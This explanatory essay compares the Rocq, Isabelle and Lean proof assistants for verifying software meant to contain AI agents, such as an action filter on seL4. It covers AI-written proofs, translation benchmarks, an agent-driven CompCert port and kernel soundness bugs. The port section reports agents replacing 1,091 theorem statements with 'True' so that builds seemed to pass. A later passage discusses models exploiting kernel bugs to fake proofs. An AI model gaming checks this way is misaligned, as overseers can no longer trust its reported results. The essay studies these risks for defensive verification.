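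In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude turned these tests into theorems, in a collaboration with a company called Theorem. The change is in how many inputs the claim covers:

```
fuzz test:  for many random inputs x,       run(x) does not crash
theorem:    for every input x under 64 MB,  run(x) exits normally
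```

"Exits normally" rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. Assertions are checks written by the programmer, so some tests can express more than the absence of crashes. For example, a test might compress the input, decompress the result and assert that it equals the original. The matching theorem would cover that property for every input within the limit.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points in 123 libraries within a few weeks, and fixed bugs it found along the way. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts their total length at 180 million lines, an average of about 750,000 per entry point.

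Starting from tests saves a team from inventing a specification for every library, but the theorems inherit the limits of the tests. If the C filter above read an action from its input and returned it without checking `mask`, it would never crash, so a theorem of this kind would hold for it even though it let every forbidden action through.

The proofs also depend on a simplified environment. Each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a formal model of Linux, and includes all its libraries in one file. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that the programs used musl, a small C library. Anthropic acknowledged that most people run this software on x86 or Arm processors with a larger library, glibc. A theorem about the RISC-V program does not carry over to the x86 one, because the two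 run different instructions. The theorem is still good evidence about the shared source code, since a bug there would normally affect both programs.

Outsiders can recheck only part of the work. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets whose code did not need to change, the specifications it could not prove, and the parts of the trusted computing base that were not yet public.

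In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that proving facts about compiled programs is a good way to shrink the trusted computing base. It removes the compiler from the base, and one machine model can serve many programming languages. But he considers the remaining base "still huge", because it contains models of the processor and Linux. He also wants people who call software "formally verified" to say which properties they proved. Readers used to assume that the properties were worthwhile, because the work was expensive and closely reviewed. AI has removed the expense, so that assumption is no longer safe.

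The team probably chose Rocq because its members knew it. Anthropic lists Zeldovich, who worked on the xv6 proof, among the authors. Another author, Jason Gross, formalized Löb's theorem in Agda and later worked on Fiat Cryptography, a Rocq project whose generated code runs in Chrome. *lf-lean* describes a tool Theorem had already built that takes Rocq source code as input. Rocq's separation logics and processor models would also have been a good reason to choose it. But the result does not show that the same project would have failed in Lean, and Google DeepMind announced a comparable project in Lean less than three weeks later.

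### seL4 in Isabelle

Isabelle's main asset for software verification is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is an operating system kernel that does only a few essential jobs, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4's C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or writes outside its own data, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

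The verified kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The proof took about 20 person-years, including developing methods and tools. Verifying the C code turned up 144 defects that testing had missed. xv6 is about three-quarters the size of that kernel, and its verification took 102 days. This suggests progress, but the comparison can overstate it because the xv6 theorem is different and its proof could build on two decades of other people's work.

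Later theorems about seL4 are especially relevant to containing an AI system. Programs on seL4 can affect one another only through capabilities, which are unforgeable permissions that the kernel tracks. One theorem shows that a program can't change anything its capabilities don't cover. Another shows that it can't learn anything it has no permission to learn, except perhaps through timing. The xv6 proof has no counterpart to the second guarantee, but it covers eight processor cores running at once, while the established seL4 proofs assume a single core.

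For some Arm and RISC-V processors, the seL4 team also checked that gcc's machine code matches the C code. They used a separate tool that relies on SMT solvers, so this check depends on more than Isabelle's kernel. On x86, the proof stops at the C code. In every version, the team had to assume that some low-level code and the hardware behave correctly.

Since 2020, the seL4 Foundation has coordinated maintenance of the kernel and its proofs, with money from member organizations. Anyone who changes verified code also has to repair the proof, and automatic checks rerun the proofs. A project that uses seL4 unmodified can rely on these proofs without working on them, but one that modifies the kernel needs people who can work on large Isabelle proofs.

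Isabelle has no verified C compiler with CompCert's range, but it has AutoCorres, which translates C code into higher-order logic so that users can reason about it with ordinary Isabelle tactics. Wherever C's behaviour might be undefined, the translation adds a condition that the user must prove. For the filter above, the user would have to prove that `a` is less than 64, and trying to do so would expose the bug.

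### Lean and Rust

Most of Lean's software verification is recent, and much of it concerns Rust, a language whose compiler prevents many memory errors. The Rust compiler tracks which part of a program may change each piece of data. A tool called Aeneas uses this information to translate Rust into Lean functions that don't mention memory at all. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, explain that every translated function has one of three results:

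- `ok`, with a value, if the Rust function returns normally
- `fail`, if it stops with an error, for example because a number became too large
- `div`, if it never finishes

To verify a Rust version of the filter, a user would prove that it returns `ok` with an allowed action for every input. As with AutoCorres, the proof would fail until the programmer handled action 64, because the translation treats an oversized shift as an error. A C program logic would also require the user to describe the memory involved, but Aeneas relies on Rust's own rules for that.

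Microsoft uses Aeneas on SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, which it is rewriting in Rust. Engineers write normal Rust, not a subset designed for verification, and the proofs must be updated as they optimize the code for particular processors. A presentation on Lean's website quotes Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

Aeneas can't handle code marked `unsafe`, where the Rust compiler's guarantees do not apply. According to the same presentation, about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software come from such code. A team at Google is building Anneal to handle unsafe code. With Anneal, a programmer writes a Lean specification in the comments next to the code, and an AI agent can then write the proof. For operations whose internals Anneal cannot analyze, the programmer states what they require and guarantee, and Lean accepts those statements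 as axioms. A false axiom could make the whole proof worthless, so someone has to review each one.

In May 2026, Klaus and colleagues tried Aeneas and a similar tool, Hax, on cryptographic code for the Ethereum Foundation. An AI prover proved two bounds on a scheduling function without help. The researchers still had to choose the specifications and find the loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. They also lost time because their tools required different versions of Lean. Newer models may need less help.

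Lean is most attractive when a program's correctness depends on advanced mathematics. SampCert, a Lean project at Amazon, generates the random noise that protects individuals' privacy in statistical data. The proof that the noise has the right distribution uses Fourier analysis from Mathlib. SampCert has over 12,000 lines of proof, and Amazon uses it in a commercial product. Mathlib would similarly help a safety project verify a statistical monitor, such as one that raises an alarm when an agent's error rate exceeds a limit.

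Lean has been slow at verifying long programs. A common way to verify a program is to step through its commands and collect what must be true after each one. Andres Erbsen, a Google engineer who had long worked in Rocq, wrote a small test of this method in which Lean's running time grew faster than the length of the program. Adam Chlipala's group had documented the same problem in Rocq. Lean's developers responded with a new framework, SymM. On Erbsen's test, its running time grew in proportion to program length, up to 1,000 steps. In preliminary results, a verifier that had been about three times slower than Dafny was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks after moving to SymM.

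Lean users have also started to verify machine code. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions, with over three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the total at about 6.5 million lines and explains that the theorem covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library.

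Two security companies, Zellic and V12, began modelling x86 programs in Lean in September 2026. x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V. A string-comparison function that glibc runs at start-up has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version for their processor, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in musl's RISC-V version. Leip reports a proof about a complete run of a glibc program, from when Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem has many conditions, including a particular processor model, and it allows the program to crash before its main part begins. But most server software runs on x86, so a safety project may prefer this to a neater theorem about a processor it doesn't use.

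### Tools that serve several proof assistants

Some of the most useful resources can be used in more than one system. The official description of RISC-V is written in Sail, a language for defining processors. Translators can convert Sail descriptions into definitions for Rocq, Isabelle or Lean. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the Rocq version. The Ethereum Foundation uses the Lean version to verify a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly.

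Similar tools translate source code. Hax can translate Rust code into Lean, Rocq or F\*, another verification language, though Klaus and colleagues found its Lean output less mature than its F\* output. Aeneas can also translate into several systems besides Lean, while rocq-of-rust translates only into Rocq.

These tools make the choice of proof assistant less permanent, since a team that switches can regenerate its definitions, though not its proofs. The translators also become part of the trusted computing base, and they contain mistakes. During the xv6 work, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in Sail's Lean translator as well as the one in the RISC-V model itself.

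### An action filter, link by link

Suppose a team wants to deploy the filter. An AI agent's code runs in one process and may send requests only to the filter, which runs in another. The filter returns an action and passes it to a third program, the executor, which carries it out. The team wants to prove that the executor never receives a forbidden action.

The decision rule takes a few lines in any of the three systems, as the first section showed. The systems differ in what they provide for the other links.

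| Link | Rocq | Isabelle | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code obeys the rule | VST or RefinedC, for C | AutoCorres, for C | Aeneas, for safe Rust |
| Machine code matches the source | CompCert, as far as assembly | seL4's checking tool, on some processors | A new port of CompCert for C, nothing for Rust |
| Proofs directly about machine code | Islaris and the xv6 framework | Sail's processor models | DeepMind's and Zellic's models |
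| Operating system isolates the agent | xv6, CertiKOS | seL4 | A recent port of the xv6 proof |

With Rocq, the team could write the filter in C, prove it correct with VST and compile it with CompCert. The proof would then cover every step from the decision rule to the assembly code. The assembler and linker would remain unverified, and the theorem would not show that the operating system protects the filter's memory.

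The xv6 framework could close both of those gaps. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified small programs such as `echo` and `grep` along with the kernel, and the team could verify the filter in the same way. The agent would run in the restricted mode, with a channel to the filter as its only open file. A single theorem could then cover the filter, the kernel and the boundary between them. But xv6 lacks most of what an AI agent's tools need from an operating system, so the team would have to either write and verify the missing parts or let the agent do very little.

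In Isabelle, the team would run the filter and the agent on seL4 and give the agent only one capability, to send messages to the filter. The existing theorems would then show that the agent can't bypass the filter or tamper with it. seL4 is already used in products and can host Linux in a compartment, so the agent could keep its usual software. The team could use AutoCorres to verify the filter's source code. To extend the proof to the filter's machine code, they would have to adapt seL4's checking tool, which was designed for the kernel. Otherwise they would have to trust the C compiler. A device that can write to memory directly could also bypass the kernel's protections, so the team would have to restrict or trust any such devices.

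In Lean, the team would write the filter in Rust and verify it with Aeneas. This is probably the easiest route for a team of ordinary programmers, but it leaves the Rust compiler unverified. The team could avoid the compiler by having AI agents write the filter in assembly and prove it correct as they go. A researcher at zkSecurity does this for RISC-V programs in Lean. The idea comes from a 2013 paper about Rocq, but it used to take too much manual work. The approach seems feasible for a filter of a few dozen instructions. The operating system would still be Linux, which nobody has verified, unless the team used the Lean port of the xv6 proof and accepted the same restrictions as in Rocq.

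Combining the best parts of different proof assistants is harder than it looks from the table. A Rocq proof about the filter and an Isabelle proof about seL4 may both be correct but impossible to combine directly, because each uses its own definitions of memory and system calls. The team would have to compare those definitions by hand, and neither proof assistant would check the comparison.

No system supplies a proof about the executor. This problem is easy to miss when actions are numbered, because the filter and the executor are unlikely to interpret the number 12 differently. But real agents send text, which the two programs can interpret differently. If the filter allows an agent to delete any file whose name begins with `notes/`, the agent can request to delete `notes/../keys`. The filter accepts the prefix, but the executor interprets `..` as "go up one folder" and deletes `keys`,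 even though the filter's theorem is still true. To rule this out, the team would have to verify the executor as well, or have the filter turn each request into one of a fixed set of actions before passing it on.

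## Does the choice still matter when AI writes and translates the proofs?

The team in the last example could not combine a Rocq proof about its filter with an Isabelle proof about seL4. If AI could translate either proof with little effort, the team could combine them more easily, and starting in the wrong proof assistant would be less risky.

In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, Lean's creator, de Moura, argues that the choice "matters more, not less" as AI does more of the work. He says a powerful tactic can replace hundreds of routine steps, leaving more of the model's effort for strategy. Clear error messages help it correct mistakes. Expressive types and a large library keep proofs short, and short proofs make better training data, which leads to better models and a better library. He points out that AlphaProof, Aristotle and SEED Prover, from three different companies, all used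 Lean and reached medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. That shows where the data and tools were in 2024 and 2025. It is weaker evidence about Lean's design, because none of the companies built the same system on Isabelle or Rocq for comparison.

Paulson, by contrast, thinks AI can easily translate readable, structured proofs between proof assistants, so that "you no longer need to worry about which one you choose". He gives no example, and says his experience with AI-written proofs is limited. His claim also covers only readable proofs. A bare list of tactics gives a translator less information, so how a team writes its proofs matters even if he is right.

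De Moura is mostly discussing how AI writes new proofs, and Paulson how it moves finished ones, so both could be right.

### Translating a file in one attempt

*ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) is the broadest test of translation so far. It tested five language models on translating files between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, a relative of Isabelle, in all 12 directions. The files contain 6,848 theorems. A proof translation counted as a success only if the target system accepted the whole file, with every proof complete. The models had one attempt, could not look anything up and saw no error messages.

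The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 10.5% of proof translations. It succeeded on 29.7% of self-contained files, which include their own definitions and assumptions, but only 5.2% of files from real libraries. Each library file proves a well-known theorem, such as the irrationality of the square root of 2.

The Markov example from the section on Mathlib shows why libraries make translation so hard. The Lean proof cites the theorem `mul_meas_ge_le_lintegral`. Isabelle's library has the same inequality, but calls it `nn_integral_Markov_inequality` and writes the condition X ≥ ε as 1 ≤ c · X. A model could translate the logic correctly and still fail by guessing the wrong name, or by using the right theorem as if it had Lean's form. A self-contained file avoids this problem because it includes everything the proof cites.

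The library files are also about three times as long, which makes them harder, but Wu and colleagues found them harder even after controlling for length. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025), a smaller study, provides similar evidence. It found that models wrote correct Rocq proofs significantly more often when they could see the definitions and lemmas that a theorem depended on, or the earlier part of its file.

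Sharing a logic helped much less than one might expect. These are the success rates for all five models together:

| Direction | Statements | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Lean to Rocq | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Rocq to Lean | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| Lean to Isabelle | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Isabelle to Lean | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Rocq to Isabelle | 19.9% | 2.7% |
| Isabelle to Rocq | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Translating proofs from Rocq to Lean had the lowest success rate of all, even though the two have similar logics. Statements were easy to translate into Isabelle, but proofs were hard. Wu and colleagues suggest that Isabelle's structured language helps models write well-formed declarations, but that a complete proof needs more exact intermediate facts and better control of the automation.

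These results slightly support Paulson. Counting HOL Light as a target too, about 4.8% of proof translations out of Isabelle succeeded, compared with 3.5% out of Lean and 2.8% out of Rocq. We would expect this if readable proofs were easier to translate, but the counts are small (53 successes against 39 and 31), and the files differ in other ways.

### Accepted translations with the wrong meaning

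For statements, even these low figures are too generous. When a proof assistant accepts a translated statement, it has confirmed that the statement is well formed. It has no access to the original, so it cannot tell whether the two mean the same thing. Suppose a model translated the guard theorem from Rocq into Lean like this:

```lean
theorem shield_ok {A : Type} (allowed : A → Bool) (fallback a : A)
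    (h : allowed fallback = true) (h' : allowed a = true) :
    allowed (shield allowed fallback a) = true
```

The extra assumption `h'` is that the proposed action is already allowed. Lean would accept the statement, and a model could easily prove it, but the theorem no longer covers the forbidden actions that the guard is meant to block.

Wu and colleagues looked for such errors in 322 translated competition problems that Lean had accepted. They had Lean try to derive each translation from a reference version of the problem, and the reference version from the translation. Both derivations succeeded for 174 problems, or 54.0%. For 16 others, Lean derived the translation from the reference but not the reverse, which is the pattern that `h'` would produce. The remaining 132 failed in both directions. Some of these may still be correct, because the search used a fixed list of tactics and could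 have missed a derivation.

The models that produced the most accepted statements did not produce the most faithful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest acceptance rate across the whole benchmark, but 83.8% of its accepted Lean statements passed the equivalence test. The figure was 34.5% for GPT-5.5, which had the highest acceptance rate.

This test needs a trusted Lean version of each statement for comparison. A safety team translating a new theorem would not have one, so it would have to check the translation against the original by reading both.

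### Rule-based translators and ports by hand

Some translators use fixed rules instead of a language model. Several work within the family of systems that share higher-order logic. One imports HOL4 proofs into Isabelle by repeating each basic inference, and OpenTheory gives the family a common file format. Dedukti is a more general language for encoding many logics and their proofs, so it can be used to translate proofs between systems.

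Rule-based translation involves no guessing, but it doesn't remove the library problem. An imported theorem about the real numbers is about the imported version of them, not the target library's version. Someone has to connect the two versions before anyone can combine the theorem with the library's own results.

Babel-formal, a 2025 project by Stoskopf, Cohen and Tabareau, combines the two approaches for Lean and Rocq. It gives a language model the proof term as well as the tactics, since proof terms in the two systems are similar. The original test set was small, with 14 files and 117 lemmas. The method would be harder to apply to Isabelle, which doesn't keep proof terms by default.

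The most thorough port by people is of Iris, the Rocq logic for concurrent programs described in the previous section. *Iris in Lean* (de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds all of Iris's core except one experimental feature. A large group worked on the port for several years and used AI agents only late in the work.

The team that ported Iris from Rocq to Lean had reasons much like de Moura's. They wanted to write new tactics more easily, use Lean's automation and draw on Mathlib, and they hoped for better speed. In their example of a verified sorting program, `grind` proves the last facts about order and permutation. They also used Mathlib to build a logic for programs that make random choices. At one point Lean's built-in search for type-class instances did not do what Iris needed, but because the search is written in Lean, they could reuse much of its code in their own version.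 Several of them had built Iris in Rocq, so their experience is better evidence for de Moura's view than praise from Lean's own developers.

De Medeiros and colleagues also labelled each Lean definition and theorem with the name of its Rocq counterpart. An automatic check compares these labels with the Rocq version and opens an issue when they go out of date. A safety team that ports a proof could do the same with little effort, and would need something similar if the original is still changing.

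### CompCert in six weeks

In August and September 2026, AI agents completed a similarly ambitious port much faster. One expert directed many agents at once as they moved the verified core of CompCert, a C compiler, from Rocq to Lean. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol at first and later GPT-6-astra. Their Lean version has 392,000 lines, including comments and blank lines, more than twice as many as the original. They proved all 4,908 theorems and other obligations on the project's list, using no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

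Wang and colleagues organized the work so that agents would not build on one another's mistakes:

1. Agents looked for places where Rocq and Lean differ enough to cause trouble, and tried out solutions on a small scale.
2. They divided the compiler into 166 units and translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most proofs blank.
3. Other agents compared the translations with the Rocq source and repaired them.
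4. Agents then wrote the proofs in parallel, without permission to change the statements.
5. They connected the result to CompCert's unverified parts to make a working compiler.

One early problem concerned programs that run forever, which CompCert describes by an infinite sequence of events. Rocq can define an infinite sequence directly as a piece of data, but the version of Lean the agents used could not, so they used a function that takes a position (0, 1, 2 and so on) and returns the event there. They then had to check that CompCert's arguments about endless programs still worked with this representation.

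The first full review in step 3 found that agents had replaced 1,091 statements with `True`. In Lean, such a theorem looks like this:

```lean
theorem compiler_correct : True := trivial
```

`True` is a proposition that always holds, so the kernel accepts the proof, but only the theorem's name still mentions a compiler. The agents' builds had seemed to succeed, but the project's main file did not import any of the translated files, so building it had not checked them.

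The team completed eleven broad rounds of review. Review and repair used about 59% of the recorded tokens, far more than writing the proofs, but two mistakes still reached step 4. In one, a theorem about floating-point numbers had lost two assumptions, which the agents discovered by proving the translated statement false. In the other, a faulty conversion between number formats turned 1 into 0. The agents could not have found a statement that was merely too weak by proving it false.

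Of the expert's 1,071 substantive messages, 88.8% dealt with organizing the work, and only three offered a technical idea. One of the three was a suggestion for repairing the `True` statements, which an agent corrected. These counts do not show that an amateur could have done the same job, because they leave out the time the expert spent reading and thinking. A single decision can also matter more than hundreds of routine messages.

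### Is the port faithful?

No one has proved that the Lean definitions match the Rocq ones. Wang and colleagues rely on the reviews and on testing. They ran both compilers on about 18,800 programs, and the intermediate code was identical after each of nine stages. They also fed 37.4 million inputs to 202 basic functions, and both versions gave bit-for-bit identical results.

These tests check the compiler's behavior but not the Lean definition of what a C program means, on which the main theorem depends. If that definition mistakenly treated some ordinary operation as undefined, like the oversized shift in the previous section, the theorem would guarantee nothing about programs that use the operation. The compiler would behave as before, so every test would still pass. Only a reader who compared the two definitions would find the error.

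That comparison was less complete than the team had planned. In the last review of the list of obligations, 25 of the 166 units had no accepted result. The expert went ahead after some repairs and a targeted recheck, and skipped the planned final review.

The agents used 83.5 billion tokens on record, though some sessions have no usage figures. Nearly all of these were tokens the agents read, many of them repeatedly. They wrote about 288 million tokens, roughly a twentieth of what the Fermat formalization used. The Lean compiler takes about twice as long as the original to compile a program, but the programs it produces run at almost the same speed.

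### Why one attempt fails and a long run succeeds

The two results can be reconciled. A library file in the translation benchmark has 21 lemmas on average. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each lemma right, independently of the others, it would get the whole file right with probability 0.9²¹, or about 11%. An agent that can run the proof assistant would see which lemmas had failed (about two, on average), keep the rest and retry the failed ones.

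In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) let models search Mathlib and use Lean's feedback as they wrote verified programs. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 tasks with up to 50 model calls per task. These were new proofs rather than translations, but the difficulties are similar.

Feedback did not always make agents efficient. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), an engineer credited Lean's strictness with giving Claude detailed information about its mistakes. He still thought the project took longer than it would have by hand, because Claude occasionally misunderstood a concept in a way that caused no error and then built on the misunderstanding. The CompCert port used much stronger models and put separate reviewers between the definitions and the proofs, which addresses that problem.

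The port also avoided much of the library mismatch that made the single attempts fail. CompCert includes many of its own foundations, and the agents rebuilt them in Lean instead of matching each one to something in Mathlib. The floating-point library alone became 51,000 lines. Rebuilding the foundations made the translation more direct, but anyone who wants to combine the port with Mathlib may have to prove that some of its definitions agree with Mathlib's.

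The comparison is also uneven because the benchmark results include every failure, whereas CompCert4Lean is one successful project. Teams whose ports fail are less likely to write about them.

Paulson is therefore right that AI can move a large development between systems, at least from Rocq to Lean and for a team that can pay for it, but "easily" is too strong. Most of the effort went into making sure that the new statements meant the same as the old ones. That effort depends more on the number and difficulty of the definitions than on the length of the proofs, so a safety project with 30 definitions and a million lines of proof might be easier to port than one with 3,000 definitions and short proofs.

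This also supports a part of de Moura's argument that depends little on how well AI writes proofs. He thinks somebody must read the formal statement, because an AI's plain-English summary could introduce an error where correctness matters most. A team should care whether its members, and the people it hopes to convince, can read definitions in the system it chooses.

### Does AI work better in Lean?

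Wang and colleagues tested this by asking an agent, GPT-6-astra, to make the Rocq and Lean versions of the compiler produce faster programs while keeping the correctness theorem proved. The agent had 24 hours of active work on each version. On 29 small test programs, code from its Lean compiler ran 11.7% faster than code from the original CompCert, and code from its Rocq compiler ran 2.3% faster. On a set of larger programs, the gains were 6.9% for Lean and 2.2% for Rocq.

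The agent tried more ideas in Lean, producing 106 variants that passed a full build with all their proofs, compared with 40 in Rocq, while using a similar number of tokens. It also added three new optimizations to the Lean compiler and proved them correct. One unrolls loops, copying the body of a loop so that the compiler can simplify several repetitions together. In Rocq, the agent mostly adjusted existing settings.

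Two other models took the same test. The first two columns below use the 29 small programs, with the original CompCert as the baseline. The Lean compiler had already changed a little before the tests began, so the last two columns compare each result with the version its agent started from, using all 39 small and large test cases. The values in those two columns are ratios of the published figures.

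| Model | Rocq, against original | Lean, against original | Rocq, against own start | Lean, against own start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 2.3% | 11.7% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.8% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Lean is ahead in every row, but the difference is large only for GPT-6-astra. The smaller differences may be noise. The same starting version of the Lean compiler measured 1.8% faster than the original in one set of tests, 3.2% faster in another and 0.4% slower in a third. For GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek, some test programs also had different inputs in the two systems.

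Each model had only one run in each system, so luck could explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues say they cannot separate the model's skill in each language from the effects of the proof automation, the layout of the code or the ideas it happened to try. Another possible reason is that agents, some of them running GPT-6-astra, had just written the Lean version and may have arranged it in a way that suited them, while people wrote the Rocq version over many years. A fairer test would repeat the runs several times and include a Rocq version that agents had reorganized.

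Other evidence suggests that the tools around a proof assistant can matter as much as its language. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge, 2026) compares different programs for connecting the same model to Rocq, using the same problems. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 50% of 244 competition problems when it could only compile whole files, 72% with an established set of tools, and 80% with a new set. The new tools let it apply one tactic at a time, undo steps and try several automatic tactics at once. An AI model designed them by proposing features and keeping those that helped.

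Viennot and colleagues then rebuilt the same tools for Lean and tried them on 60 harder problems. Sonnet solved 33% with them, the same as with the compiler alone, and 42% with an existing Lean toolset. This shows that a good interface for one system may not be good for another, though Sonnet may also have practised with the existing Lean tools during training. Because the problem sets differ, the figures don't show whether Sonnet is better at Lean or Rocq. One feature tested for Rocq was a set of "Lean-ism hints", which suggests that models sometimes use Lean conventions when they write Rocq.

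The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore treats such comparisons as comparisons of whole "system stacks", which include the language, the library and the tools. A result from one stack may not hold if any part of that stack changes.

In one small experiment, Wu and colleagues did test the same models on the same problems in every system. Five models translated 100 competition problems from English into formal statements, again in one attempt. Rocq accepted 32.7% of the results, Lean 10.8% and Isabelle 8.6%. Lean's rate is low considering how much Lean code is in models' training data. One possible reason is that Lean and Mathlib change so often that names a model learned in training no longer work. An agent could look up the new names, so the ranking may not hold in longer runs. The experiment also measured only whether each system accepted the statements, which, as shown above,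 is a weak test of whether they preserve the problems' meaning.

The best evidence that AI can work well outside Lean is what models have already produced. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) reports that an agent proved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition, in 5,542 lines of Rocq. It solved the first four within two hours, but another took until the 46th hour. Rocq's standard automation could not solve any of them on its own. Months later, agents wrote most of the xv6 proof and the 180 million lines about software libraries, also in Rocq.

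A team with a working Rocq development therefore has little reason to move to Lean just to get AI help. The case is less clear for Isabelle. Models write usable Isabelle proofs and can call Sledgehammer, but there seems to be no AI-written Isabelle development as large as the largest ones in Lean and Rocq. A project that expects agents to write most of its proofs should try a representative part of the work in Isabelle before committing to it.

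## How far can each system be trusted when an AI writes the proofs?

When AI agents write a proof of a million lines, nobody reads it. People who use the result rely on the proof assistant, and three things can go wrong. The kernel may have a soundness bug and accept a proof of something false. The proof may depend on an assumption that nobody noticed. Or the proof may be valid but establish a different statement from the one people had in mind.

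Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes but are meant to be valid, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the reader or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This seems a sensible precaution, because the recipient usually can't tell what a model was optimizing for.

### Soundness bugs found in 2026

In March 2026, a researcher using Claude found seven soundness bugs in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Rocq's developers keep a public list of such bugs, with the versions affected and the component that caused each one. Past bugs have come from the module system, the fast evaluation machinery and the rules that stop a type from containing itself.

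In July, Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in Lean's kernel that could let it accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. According to Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026), only a malicious metaprogram could exploit the bug. A metaprogram is code that runs while Lean processes a file, such as a tactic. Metaprograms can also send definitions directly to the kernel, bypassing earlier checks.

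A more embarrassing case followed within days. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, who had earlier worked on the self-modifying agents in HOL4, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

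The disproof was wrong. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. The disproof relied on two unrelated mistakes, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean's kernel skipped a type check in certain nested definitions, such as a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees. Nanoda made that check but skipped a different one, an omission its developers had fixed a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

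The bug also affected comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for untrusted proofs, according to Lean's notes on version 4.32.2 (2026). Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more mistakes, using an AI specialized in cybersecurity. Lean's notes on version 4.33.0 (2026) list 12 kernel changes, including the two July fixes. According to these notes, five of the changes fix soundness problems and a sixth fixes a possible one. Two of the five problems affected people who used comparator without an external checker.

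Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. The bug was in how the runtime, the low-level code that supports compiled Lean programs, handled text. The company found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review, and Lean's developers have fixed it.

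Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. One, described by Paulson, came from checking proofs in parallel. When one proof got stuck, other threads carried on as if it would succeed, so a failed proof could look finished. An older bug let individually harmless definitions refer to one another in a circle. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu reported it in 2015, and Isabelle's developers added a check that rejects such circles. Paulson writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that, for all he knows, somebody will find a monstrous new bug tomorrow.

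### Why bug counts do not rank the systems

In March, the count of soundness problems was seven to nothing in Lean's favour. By 10 August, Lean's release notes listed five. The count rose because more people were searching Lean's kernel, and with stronger models, not because the kernel had become worse. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel, in its other checkers and in other proof assistants. A low count for Isabelle could mean that its kernel is better, or that fewer people have searched it with a strong model.

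The counts also mix bugs of different importance. Some can affect an ordinary user by accident, while others need a metaprogram written to trigger them. Patched bugs also matter less than undiscovered ones. It is more useful to ask whether an honest proof could trigger the bug, whether a separate checker rejects the false proof, and how quickly the developers release a fix.

The record is reassuring for proofs written in good faith. In a 2012 reply to Schmalz (2012) on the Isabelle mailing list, Paulson said he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties.

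AI could change this, because a model under pressure to deliver a proof might find it easier to exploit the kernel than to prove the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote on 3 December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try this unless somebody had explicitly asked it to, in publicity stunts meant to make the agent look sneaky. He follows these bugs closely, so his report is good evidence that the behaviour is rare, but he could only report the cases that people noticed. The discoveries of 2026 also show that models can now find such bugs, so a safety project shouldn't assume that they will never have a reason to use one.

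### A smaller kernel or a second checker?

Paulson's design lesson from the Collatz bug is that stored proof terms are a useless burden. In July 2026 he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He compares stored proof terms to a spare car that people tow everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that it doesn't work either.

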